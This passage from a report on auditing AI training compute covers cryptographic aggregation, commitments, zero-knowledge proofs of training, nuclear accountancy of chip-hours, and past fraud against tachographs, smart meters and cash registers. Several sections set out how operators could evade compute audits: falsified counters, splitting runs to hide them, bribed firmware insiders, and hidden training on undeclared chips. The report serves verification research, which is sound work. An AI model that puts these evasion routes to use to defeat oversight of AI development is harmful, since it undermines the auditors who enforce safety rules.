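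If chip C fails before sending its number, the masks it shared with A and B don't cancel. The auditor would get 303 + 919, which wraps around to 222, instead of the correct total of 55 for A and B. The example cluster would have about ten chip failures a day, so it would need a recovery procedure in which the remaining chips disclose the masks they shared with the failed one. The chips must keep their other masks from the auditor, who could subtract them to recover each chip's number.

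*Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (McDougall, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for GPU counters, designed to let chip makers learn how customers use their products without seeing any one customer's work. Each GPU occasionally samples a counter and encrypts the result in a way that still allows addition. One server adds the encrypted values, which it cannot read, and the chip maker decrypts only the combined result.

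In a simulation with 100,000 GPUs, the system slowed applications by 0.045% on average. It needed one aggregation server, at a cost of about $6,000 a year. Within eight hours, it collected data on more than 99% of the applications.

The design would need changes before an auditor could use it. It assumes that the server and the chip maker don't collude, and that everyone follows the procedure, even if some try to learn secrets from the data they receive. But an operator hiding a training run might send false values. The system routes messages through an anonymity network so that nobody can tell which user sent them, whereas an auditor has to know whose chips a total covers. It also samples counters to build statistics, so it wouldn't record every operation.

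### Commitments that add up

Secure aggregation gives the auditor a total but no way to return to the readings behind it. A commitment fixes a hidden number so that its owner can't change it later. An ordinary hash of a meter reading isn't enough, because an auditor could hash every plausible reading and look for a match. The chip therefore has to mix in a random number. In an additive commitment, the chip calculates

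commitment = *g*^reading × *h*^random number,

where *g* and *h* are public numbers and the multiplication wraps around at a very large prime. Nobody may know which power of *g* equals *h*, because that would let a cheat open the commitment to a different reading.

Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so multiplying commitments adds the hidden readings. Suppose the three chips use the random numbers 60, 15 and 42. Then

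(*g*^24 × *h*^60) × (*g*^31 × *h*^15) × (*g*^18 × *h*^42) = *g*^73 × *h*^117.

The operator gives the auditor only the two sums, 73 and 117. The auditor multiplies the three commitments and checks that the result equals *g*^73 × *h*^117. If the operator had claimed a total of 60, the check would fail.

The chips could log commitments instead of readings, and the operator could later open the sum for any job, month or group of chips. But overlapping sums can expose single readings. If an auditor learns that the readings of chips A, B and C add up to 73 and that those of A and B add up to 55, the auditor can work out that C's reading is 18. Audit rules would have to limit which overlapping sums an auditor can request.

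In 2011, Alfredo Rial and George Danezis described a smart electricity meter that certifies its readings but gives them only to the household. The household's computer calculates the bill, using prices that may change during the day, and proves to the electricity company that the bill is correct. If a reading is hidden in an additive commitment, raising the commitment to the power of the price multiplies the reading by that price. Under a compute law, the same step could give 8-bit operations less weight than 16-bit ones without revealing how many of each a developer used.

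### Proving that a hidden total obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. For example, it could show that the three chips' total stayed below a limit of 100 without disclosing that the total was 73.

The proof shows that the gap between the limit and the total isn't negative. The auditor can calculate a commitment to the gap, 100 − 73 = 27, by dividing *g*^100 by the combined commitment. The operator then writes the gap in binary, as 0011011, and commits to each digit separately. Short proofs show that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together the digits represent the hidden gap. If the total were 110, the gap would be −10, which wraps around to a number far too large for seven binary digits.

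Additive commitments also need this proof. Without it, an operator whose software created the commitments could reduce the total by including a false reading such as −50. The proof shows that the reading in each commitment lies between zero and the most computation a chip could do in the period measured.

Proofs like these take little computation because they involve only a few additions and comparisons. They can show that a total is below a threshold, but not that the operations belonged to a particular model. To show which model they belonged to, the developer would have to prove facts about the training itself.

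### Proving the training

Existing zero-knowledge proofs of machine learning are far too slow for a frontier training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that proving training takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, the example cluster would need more than 120,000 years to prove its 90-day run.

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a method that they expect to add only 2–10% to the cost of training. It avoids most of the work by proving a random sample of calculations:

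1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of one training step.
2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step and add them to a hash chain. Equipment on the network separately hashes the data that passes between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step and some of its results at random.
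4. The developer loads the saved weights, repeats that step and passes the values to a proving program.
5. The program proves that the values match the earlier hashes and that the sampled calculations are correct. If at least 1% of the values in a matrix are wrong, 4,605 random samples will almost certainly include one.

The auditor never sees the weights, the data or the description, although the length of the hash chain gives away the number of layers. The method produces three types of proof:

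- **A genesis proof**, made once at the start. The auditor chooses random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that one complete training step on them followed the private description.
- **Step proofs**, made whenever the auditor asks. Each shows that a sampled part of the run agrees with the published hashes and, where data crossed the network, with the traffic.
- **Ex-ante attestations**, which hold the developer to limits declared in advance, such as a maximum total FLOP. Each step proof carries a running count, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the count passes the limit.

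The genesis proof doesn't show how much computation went into the starting weights. A developer could begin with a model it had already trained, unless the rules also required the random starting weights that Shavit proposed.

### Estimated and measured costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their plan with earlier systems. ZKML and zkLLM prove inference, and VeriLoRA, published in 2026, proves fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that changes only a small part of a model. The last two rows of the table follow from the team's estimates of proof size and proving speed.

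| What the proof covers | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (ZKML, measured) | 81 million weights | About one hour |
| Inference (zkLLM, measured) | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| One LoRA step (VeriLoRA, measured) | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds on an A100 |
| One layer in one full training step (2026 proposal, estimated) | 405 billion weights | About 3.5 minutes on 1,024 GPUs |
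| One full training step (2026 proposal, estimated) | 405 billion weights | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs |

At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a million steps one after another would take nearly eight years, and each step would cover only a small adjustment to a model. VeriLoRA also converts the model's numbers into a simpler form, so the calculation it proves differs slightly from the one a GPU performs. The 2026 proposal would check the GPU's actual 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

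The estimate of 2–10% covers the developer's extra work during training, not the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the proofs to use a further fraction of a percent of the training budget, which would be enough to prove very few complete steps. For a run of ten million GPU-hours, proving one complete step would use about 0.07% of the budget. Single layers take much less computation to check. Three hundred such checks would use about 0.2% of the budget and have a 95% chance of catching a developer who had falsified 1% of the layers across the run.

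Most of the training overhead comes from making the chips give exactly the same answer each time. This adds 1.6–8.2% by the proposal's estimate, which is based on a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. Hashing adds an estimated 0.5–1.5%. These figures don't apply when the GPUs in a server split each matrix between them, as they do in the typical large job that *SkeletonHunter* describes. In that case, exact repeatability with current software reduces the bandwidth between those GPUs by 64–89%. The proposal includes writing new software to avoid this loss.

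The proposal estimates that a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, or around mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. The team would first have to solve thirteen research problems. The riskiest is proving the backward part of training, in which software works out how to change the weights. Nobody has done this for a complete language model in a GPU's own arithmetic. The first target is a model with a million weights, 400,000 times smaller than the one in the cost estimates. If that attempt hit a fundamental obstacle, the team would have to redesign the method.

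Even a successful prototype would leave out much of today's frontier training. The first version covers only the pretraining of dense models in one data centre. It excludes mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, both of which Beam's developers used. Ordinary hardware faults are another difficulty. They silently corrupt perhaps 100 to 1,000 calculations in a large run, and a developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as faults.

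### False readings stay hidden

Like hash chains, masks, commitments and proofs about totals cannot show that the meter's reading is right. If chip A's counter reads 5 instead of 24, the total will be 54 instead of 73, and a proof that the total is below 60 would be valid.

Hiding the readings also makes this kind of error harder to notice. Chips that share a training job do similar amounts of work, so an auditor with open logs would quickly spot one that reported a fifth as much as the others. With secure aggregation, the auditor would see only a slightly lower total. The operator could be required to reveal a few randomly chosen readings while an inspector tested those chips. The chips in a job could also prove that their hidden readings were similar, but that would not expose a fault or hack that affected all of them equally.

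Electricity companies can compare the sum of household readings with a meter on the cable that supplies the neighbourhood. The closest equivalent for AI chips is the data centre's power meter, but estimates of FLOP from electricity use can be wrong by tens of percent, so a modest undercount would go undetected.

The proposal for proving training also includes equipment on the network, because without outside evidence a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place. The strongest version uses devices that the auditor owns. These devices can't monitor traffic between GPUs in the same server. The proofs also cover only the run that the developer declared, so a developer could prove every step of that run correctly while training a second model on other chips.

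## What does nuclear material accountancy teach about auditing compute?

An auditor can rule out undeclared training only by accounting for all the chips' time, including time spent on work that no compute law covers. Nuclear inspectors have long done something similar, looking for missing plutonium and uranium in countries where nearly all of it is in lawful use. Some proposals for AI treaties directly copy nuclear institutions. Ansari describes one by Haydn Belfield for an "International AI Agency" modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

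### Balancing a plant's books

The IAEA divides nuclear sites into areas and does the same sum for each. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives it as

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

The part in brackets is the amount the plant should hold according to its records. The operator measures the closing stock, and inspectors then verify it. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should hold 120 kg. If the operator finds only 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

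For items that staff can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, any gap between the records and the count means that someone has made a mistake or something is missing. Liquids and powders have to be measured, and every measurement has some error, so the IAEA expects a gap, which can even be negative.

The IAEA judges gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets timeliness goals for detecting a sudden theft, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. The goals below come from the IAEA's 2001 edition and can be longer in countries where the agency has concluded that everything has been declared.

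| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

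### The smallest loss the books can show

Measurement error limits what the sum can detect. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% of the material processed at a uranium enrichment plant, and 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If the invented plant extracts plutonium, its standard error is 1% of 500 kg, or 5 kg, so measurement error alone could explain a gap of 3 kg.

If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should investigate any gap above 1.64 standard errors, or 8.2 kg. A theft of exactly that size would raise the alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to hide it as to exaggerate it. For a 90% chance of detection, the loss has to be larger by another 1.28 standard errors:

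smallest reliably detectable loss = (1.64 + 1.28) × 5 kg ≈ 14.6 kg.

That is nearly two significant quantities. A plant ten times as large, with the same percentage error, could lose 146 kg, enough for about 18 bombs.

A thief can leave a gap in the books and hope that it passes for measurement error. A thief can also shrink the gap with false entries, such as records of waste that was never discarded. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Adding up the gaps from several years helps to expose slow theft, because random errors partly cancel. The error from an instrument that always reads low is harder to deal with, because it grows with the total.

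### The missing plutonium at Tokai

The Tokai plant in Japan began extracting plutonium from used fuel in 1977. In January 2003 the government announced that the total was 206 kg short, as The Japan Times reported in *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg and that the shortfall was enough for 25 bombs. The shortfall was the difference between an estimate of what the plant should have extracted and what it had extracted, not between the stock in the plant's records and the stock measured.

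Two months later the science ministry cut the shortfall to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). A constant 1% error over the plant's lifetime would come to about 69 kg, so the revised figure is within what the IAEA expects of such plants, while the original was three times as large.

Poor measurement of waste had also distorted the books, and correcting this took decades. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that inspections began in 1977, but the IAEA and Japan did not agree on random sampling of the liquid waste in storage tanks until 1996. In 1998 the agency told Japan that its measurements differed from the operator's. The two sides then improved the operator's methods while the plant was shut down. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted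 any plutonium.

At another Japanese plant, more plutonium got stuck inside the production line than the operator had expected. Officials said they knew where it was and that inspectors had verified the amount, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear information service. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, still called the plutonium unaccounted for.

The way a country publishes its figures can also obscure a gap. Japan's figures for 2004 included a 13 kg decrease from "internal processes", which combined transfers to waste with unexplained losses. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese citizens' group, reports that a member of parliament had to ask for a breakdown.

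### A balance of chip-hours

The equivalent sum for compute is

installed chip-hours = declared training + declared inference + idle time + remainder.

Researchers call this compute accounting. The term once meant only estimating how much compute a customer had used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues use it to mean comparing all available compute with all declared uses. The operator tries to show that any compute left unaccounted for is too little for a forbidden training run.

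Capacity is measured in hours, but developers usually declare work in FLOP, so the auditor must convert one into the other. Baker and colleagues describe three methods that use sensors outside the chips.

| What the auditor measures | How much the declared work explains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in which chips were active | Declared FLOP ÷ (peak speed × a high estimate of utilization) | Honest but inefficient operators can't explain all their hours |
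| Total FLOP, estimated from power | Declared FLOP × a low allowance for repeated operations | Ordinary recomputation looks like hidden work |
| Active hours and their power or traffic patterns | Hours whose pattern matches verified work | An operator might fit declared work into fewer hours without changing the pattern |

In the first method, suppose the auditor of the example cluster assumes 50% utilization, which Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve. At that rate, the declared 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP would take 34.6 million of the 43.2 million chip-hours. The developer has hidden nothing, but because it actually ran at 40%, 8.6 million hours are left unexplained. At 50% utilization, those hours would be enough for another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European threshold.

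Assuming lower utilization would avoid this false alarm but let an efficient cheat hide work. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization achievable in practice and helping inefficient operators reach it. For the second method, they suggest limiting how much a developer may recompute. Banning recomputation altogether would make training much less efficient. The second method suits inference better than training because inference involves no such repetition.

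The second method has another loophole, because one power reading can fit several kinds of work. Suppose the reading from the first server fits either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the reading from the second fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could secretly do 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, then claim to have done only 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. The auditor can close this loophole by rejecting any set of claims in which swapping the jobs between servers would have produced more of both.

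### One country's account

Take an imaginary country with five million chips, each with the same peak speed as those in the example cluster. Their capacity over a year is

5 million × 10^15 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP.

The country's invented accounts might look like this:

| Entry | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 43,800 | 100% |
| Declared training | 13,140 | 30% |
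| Declared inference | 21,900 | 50% |
| Idle time and repairs | 8,322 | 19% |
| Remainder | 438 | 1% |

The 1% remainder would be enough for about sixteen runs of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, at peak speed, or six at a more realistic 40% utilization. Ruling out even one run at 40% utilization would require a remainder below 69 million chip-hours, or 0.16% of capacity. By the same statistics as for plutonium, the standard error would have to be about 0.05%, a quarter of what the IAEA expects at an enrichment plant.

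Estimates of computation from power measurements alone are far less accurate than that and can be off by tens of percent. An error of even 5% of the country's capacity could hide about 80 runs of that size at peak speed.

False entries are as much of a problem in compute accounting as in a nuclear plant. If operators had used the 438 million hours for secret training, they could bring the remainder to zero by overstating inference by 2%. Idle time is easier to check, since a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one.

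A yearly balance would also come too late, because 1% of the country's chips, at 40% utilization, could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. Monthly accounts would be faster and more sensitive, because the run would use 1% of the chip-hours in each full month it lasted but only 0.16% of the year's total.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them. A balance of chips from opening stock to closing stock should leave no remainder. If 50,000 of the five million chips are missing, the country has lost track of as much capacity as the whole 1% remainder.

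Unlisted chips don't show up in either balance. The IAEA has the same difficulty with secret nuclear material, so it checks that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen both checks, which led in 1997 to a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of undeclared nuclear work, but computation leaves no such traces.

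This lack of residue also limits how an auditor can investigate an old discrepancy. At Tokai, inspectors could sample waste that had sat in tanks for years. An auditor who doubts last year's compute accounts can re-run declared work, but the unexplained hours have left nothing to measure. Evidence about those hours has to come from records the meters made at the time.

Nobody can stockpile chip-hours like stolen plutonium, which remains usable for decades, because an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. But a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it later. The chip-hours unaccounted for in each of four quarters could therefore be too few for a forbidden run but enough when combined, so auditors should add them up, as the IAEA does with yearly gaps in nuclear material accounts.

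Nuclear accounts can balance because plutonium that enters a plant has to leave it, stay there or decay at a known rate. Counts of operations don't balance in this way, since recomputation can push the chips' total well above the declared one. Chip-hours are easier to balance because every chip has exactly 24 hours a day, but they don't show how heavily a chip was used in each hour.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

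The IAEA treats bookkeeping as its most important measure but doesn't rely on it alone. Inspectors put seals on containers and equipment, and some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Cameras record while inspectors are away. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors have less need to measure the contents again. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, so inspectors measure the contents to check whether anything is missing.

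In a data centre, seals and cameras could show that nobody had opened, added or removed servers since the last count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests placing tamper-evident electricity meters on the supply to each server and searching for hidden cables and unmetered generators. It also borrows two IAEA practices that protect the owner. Inspectors read the devices on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner may take apart a random sample of them to check for hidden functions.

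Reactors are a closer parallel to data centres than plants like Tokai are. At some research reactors, the IAEA measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much heat the reactor produces. This can reveal whether the operator has used the reactor to make undeclared material. Like an electricity meter in a data centre, these instruments measure activity rather than the amount of material held.

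Inspections also address cheating that can't be detected from one site's records. A plant could hide a plutonium shortage during an inspection by borrowing from another plant, so the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once. Operators could hide missing chips by moving others between buildings. At fuel factories, operators regularly file data on their work without knowing when inspectors will arrive. A data centre could file hashes of its workload records under the same condition, which would stop it from tailoring its explanation to an inspection.

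*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes something like a sealed container for computation. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The groups could still generate text for customers, but their outside links would be too slow for them to join a large conventional training run. An auditor could then leave their hours out of the remainder without knowing what they had computed. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo weaken this argument.

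The IAEA bases its overall judgement of a country on all this evidence. Its board affirmed in June 2025 that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful use during 2024, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2025).

### What researchers conclude from the nuclear record

Baker first compared nuclear and AI verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Inspectors in both fields would have to monitor companies as well as governments, protect secrets, deal with well-funded attempts to cheat and track goods that also have civilian uses. Baker expected states to be less willing to accept burdensome inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority, but thought this could change as the risks became more pressing.

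Baker and colleagues (2025) argue that compute suits accounting better than the other ingredients of AI, because high-end chips have few other uses and fill large buildings. They conclude that states could eventually verify an agreement in six largely independent ways: security features in the chips, devices on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could probably evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government with loyal staff.

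*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) casts doubt on the comparison, arguing that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing equivalent can detect an AI system's harmful effects in advance. This objection is weaker for compute accounting, because chip-hours are a physical measurement. It does apply to the purpose of the accounts, since even accounts that balanced perfectly would not show whether a permitted model was dangerous.

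If a discrepancy is inconclusive, Baker and colleagues recommend that the auditor first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts like those in some arms treaties. The auditor could then inspect the suspect site more intensively, and after that ask to see more of the operator's secrets. In an extreme case, the auditor could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. That would stop any violation under way on declared chips, but could be very expensive for an honest operator.

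## How have other compulsory recorders been cheated?

Truck drivers, electricity customers and shopkeepers all use recorders whose accurate readings cost them money. Enough of them have cheated to show which parts of a metering system people attack. A cheat can tamper with the sensor as well as the stored log, bribe whoever installs or services the device, use someone else's identity, or not record at all.

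### Paper tachographs

European law limits truck drivers' hours because tired drivers cause serious accidents, and it requires most heavy trucks to have a tachograph to enforce the limits. A sensor in the gearbox sends electrical pulses to a unit in the cab, which calculates the truck's speed. Before digital models arrived in 2006, the unit drew the speed on a waxed paper chart labeled with the driver's name.

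*On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998), which the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson wrote for the British government, breaks down 1,060 British convictions for tachograph offences.

| Link attacked | Drivers' convictions (854) | Companies' convictions (206) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as missing, swapped or falsely labelled charts | 68% | 71% |
| Sensor signal, power supply, cables and seals | 25% | 21% |
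| The recording unit, often with a fitter's help | 5% | 7% |
| Hidden devices that alter the signal on command | 0.6% | 0.5% |

About seven in ten convictions involved no tampering with equipment. In a common fraud called ghosting, drivers swap trucks partway through a journey, so the charts seem to show more drivers than there were. Each chart records the truck's movements correctly but is misleading about who was working.

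The table shows what the police could prove, not how common each fraud was. Hidden devices were probably spreading, but officers had trouble finding them. Well-informed people in Britain thought that 5–10% of drivers cheated persistently and about half cheated occasionally.

Newer technology had already made tachographs easier to tamper with. Early models took the speed from a rotating cable, which tended to break if somebody jammed it. After manufacturers replaced the cable with electrical pulses, convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold.

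### Signed records and genuine cards

With a digital tachograph, each driver has a smartcard instead of a chart. The card holds 28 days of driving hours, and the unit in the cab keeps a year of records. The sensor encrypts its pulses, and digital signatures protect the records on the card and the unit. Mechanics use workshop cards to set up the unit, and inspectors have cards for reading it.

Anderson predicted that criminals would forge these cards in bulk and that going digital would do little to stop ghosting. His later review, *Monitoring and Metering* (Anderson, 2020), instead describes drivers misusing genuine cards. Some borrow a card from a friend who rarely needs it, and others get a second one by applying in another country. The EU has a database for catching duplicate applications, but it doesn't seem to work well. *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (Transport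 Online, 2026) reports that inspectors in The Hague recently stopped a driver who was using another person's card.

Encryption protected the cable but not the sensor. Drivers found ways to feed the sensor false movements, which it then encrypted and sent as usual. Commercial Motor (2010) reported that the sensor was by then the most common target for tampering on digital units.

Workshops were another weak point, because a workshop card can make existing entries unreadable. Britain requires mechanics to pass a criminal records check before they get a card, but the owner of a dishonest workshop can open a new company under someone else's name.

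Drivers can also avoid making a record at all. One way is to break the card, because a driver may legally work for 15 days while waiting for a replacement. Static electricity destroys perhaps 1% of cards each year, so the police can rarely prove that a driver broke one on purpose. Other drivers simply don't insert their card. Danish police fined one driver about €14,500 for making sixteen trips without a card, in a truck with an illegal tachograph (Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro*, 2026).

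None of these frauds required breaking a digital signature. The signatures did cause a problem in court, because the tachograph printed them as long strings of letters and digits that judges disliked and had no approved way to check. *Does Bob Go to Jail?* (Anderson, 2007) describes how the police instead used ordinary procedure, printing each record twice and sealing one copy in a bag for the appeal court.

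Inspectors also lost useful detail. An experienced officer could often see that a paper chart looked wrong, and could work out a truck's route from the speed trace. The digital system mostly shows whether the driver broke a rule. *Monitoring and Metering* concludes that the change brought no overall improvement and that Europe needed more enforcement rather than new technology.

### The smart tachograph

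The EU then began measuring movement in two ways. Since 2012 new tachographs have needed an additional motion sensor, and since June 2019 new trucks have needed a "smart" tachograph with a satellite receiver. The smart tachograph records the truck's position at the start and end of each trip and every three hours during it. It can also compare the speed calculated from satellite signals with the speed measured at the gearbox. *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph* tested this comparison on real vehicles and found that it withstood gaps in the data, timing differences and simple attempts to scale the readings. A cheat now has to falsify both sensors at once and make their signals agree.

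The second generation, compulsory in new trucks since 21 August 2023, also records border crossings automatically. It must check that signals from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, are genuine. Operators of cross-border trucks had to replace older units by the end of 2024 or by August 2025, depending on the unit's model, according to EU Reporter. The requirement extended to some vans over 2.5 tonnes in July 2026.

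Galileo's authentication service officially started on 24 July 2025 (EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations*), almost two years after the first trucks needed the new unit. The Dutch hauliers' association TLN told trans.info that the benefit would be minimal. It saw no sign that drivers often interfered with satellite signals, and said inspectors would struggle to tell whether a unit had received the necessary update. The European Commission (2025) accepts that authentication doesn't remove every risk. A receiver can reject a false signal, but it can't authenticate a blocked one.

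### What inspectors find

The European Commission (2011) estimated that several thousand trucks on Europe's main roads at any moment had a manipulated tachograph or an invalid card. Later figures count offences, which are easier to measure than undetected fraud. EU countries must check at least 3% of drivers' working days. They checked 4.7% in 2021–2022 and found 3.03 million offences, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024).

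About 12% of these offences, or roughly 360,000, concerned the recording equipment, up from 9% in the previous two years. This category includes faults as well as manipulation, so it isn't a count of fraud. Another 27% concerned driving-time records.

Inspectors found 3.8 offences per 100 working days checked at company offices, compared with 2.1 at the roadside. The Commission concludes that office visits are more efficient. Part of the difference may come from how inspectors choose companies, but offices also hold records that drivers don't carry. Over the same period, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell by 15%, and the number of devices they had for the job fell by 36%.

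Newer tachographs help inspectors decide which trucks to stop, because a roadside reader can pick up signs of misuse by radio from a moving truck. Inspectors in 13 countries took part in a week of joint checks in November 2025, and some used these readers. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* reports that they checked 368 vehicles and found 376 infringements. In Germany, technical experts found a complex manipulation device on one truck, and the authorities demanded a €30,000 deposit before it could leave. In a similar week in May 2026, inspectors checked 556 vehicles and found no problems with 272 (European Labour Authority's *556 vehicles inspected during ELA action week on road transport*). These results don't measure how common cheating is among all trucks, because inspectors choose many of the vehicles they stop.

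Inspectors also compare tachograph records with evidence the driver doesn't control. Britain checks a sample of journeys against number-plate cameras, Italy has used motorway toll data, and Dutch inspectors examine fuel and delivery records. In 1998 most tampering cases were discovered this way, for example when the recorded distance was too short for the journey.

A change in the law had one of the largest measured effects. Foreign drivers stopped in Britain often failed to appear in court months later. In March 2018 Britain let officers fine drivers immediately for past offences visible in the records, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold.

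### Electricity meters

Electricity companies bill customers for the usage their meters record, so a customer gains when the meter reads too low. Smart meters send their readings remotely, which saves the company visits but also means its staff see the meters less often.

In 2009 an electricity company in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to investigate suspected theft through its smart meters. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2012), the FBI believed that employees of the company and former employees of the meter's manufacturer were charging $300 to $1,000 to reprogram a home's meter and about $3,000 for a business's. Some customers interfered with the measurement themselves, but only at night, when no technician was likely to visit.

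An altered meter typically cut the bill by 50–75%. It still recorded some use, so it seemed to work normally. The company found alterations in about 10% of the meters it spot-checked, and the FBI estimated that losses could reach $400 million a year. If the altered meters belonged to average customers, the company would have lost only 5–7.5% of the income it was owed, so a $400 million loss would imply that it was owed at least $5.3 billion a year. The FBI's figure is more plausible if large users were more likely to cheat.

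The FBI expected this fraud to spread, but other companies have had mixed experiences. Greentech Media's *FBI Finds Smart Meter Hacking Surprisingly Easy* says that some of them ended decades of widespread theft by installing smart meters. Italy's main electricity company began installing them in 2001, largely to reduce theft, and Anderson's 2020 review reports that people regarded the programme as a success. The meters let the company move non-paying customers to prepayment without sending staff, whom gangsters had threatened.

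South African companies look for electricity theft by metering a cable that supplies about 30 houses and comparing the reading with the amount of prepaid electricity those houses have bought. The comparison gives investigators leads, but it is too noisy to prove theft because customers hoard credit and meter readers misreport when they took a reading.

### Cash registers

A restaurant can evade tax by deleting cash sales from its register. The software may be hidden in the register's own program or run from a separate device. It mainly targets the stored log, removing selected sales and adjusting the remaining records to match. By an often-quoted estimate, Germany loses up to €10 billion a year to manipulated registers, but nobody can count deleted sales directly.

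Austria has required cash registers to sign every receipt since April 2017. Each signature also covers an encrypted running total of sales and a value calculated from the previous receipt, which links the receipts in a hash chain. Because customers receive the signed receipt, an inspector can buy a coffee and later check that the sale appears in the café's log. If the signing device fails, the register must note the failure on its receipts, and the business must report any failure that lasts more than 48 hours.

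Germany's rules took effect in 2020 and require a certified security module in each electronic cash register. The module gives each transaction a number and a time at the start and signs the record at the end, so a cancelled sale still leaves an entry. Tax officials can visit unannounced, and fines can reach €25,000.

Both systems make it hard to delete a recorded sale, but neither can sign a sale that staff never enter. When the German rules began, a business could also avoid them by keeping cash in an open box and accounts on paper.

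The registers' effect on tax receipts is hard to isolate. Austria's government expected them to bring in about €900 million a year. It also raised VAT on hotel stays in 2016, the year registers became compulsory, so a rise in tax receipts from hotels could have come from either change. A fairer test would compare the sales reported by businesses that mostly take cash with those reported by similar businesses that mostly take cards.

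### Which link failed

| Link | Tachograph | Electricity meter | Cash register | Equivalent for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored log | Workshop cards made entries unreadable | Not the main target | The main target before signing | The usage log on the operator's disks |
| Sensor | The most common target on digital units | Customers interfered with the measurement | Staff didn't enter sales | The operation counters |
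| Installer or workshop | Fitters took bribes | Insiders reprogrammed meters | Suppliers provided deletion software | Firmware engineers and debugging tools |
| Identity | Drivers borrowed or duplicated cards | Thieves sold credit from stolen vending machines | — | The label that ties a job to a model |
| Decision not to record | Drivers left the card out | Customers bypassed the meter | Traders kept cash off the books | Chips missing from the directory |

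Signing the log helped most with cash registers, where cheats had been deleting stored records. It helped much less with tachographs, because most tachograph fraud either took place before the record was signed or credited the driving to the wrong driver, which is known as ghosting. An AI developer could cheat in similar ways. Splitting one training run into several declared jobs closely resembles ghosting, because every chip could count its operations correctly while the operator credited them to the wrong model.

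The smart tachograph's second sensor is a useful precedent for protecting a chip's counters. Both of the tachograph's sensors measure speed, so even a small disagreement between them is suspicious. A chip's electricity use, however, is only a rough check on its count of operations.

The Puerto Rican case suggests that an operator might find it easier to pay someone with legitimate access than to attack the chip's cryptography. Nvidia's engineers, or anyone else with the keys to change a meter's firmware, would have the same power as a mechanic with a workshop card. Rules could require that two people from different organizations approve each change and that the chip report it to the auditor immediately.

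Roadside checks are harder to copy because AI chips sit in private buildings, whereas an officer can stop any truck on a public road and see whether a card is in place. Auditors would need a legal right to make surprise visits. They could copy the radio readers by having each chip send a short signed warning about missing records or changed firmware, and use the warnings to choose which sites to visit. The higher detection rate at hauliers' offices also suggests that auditors should check invoices and scheduler records and interview staff, as well as inspect the chips.

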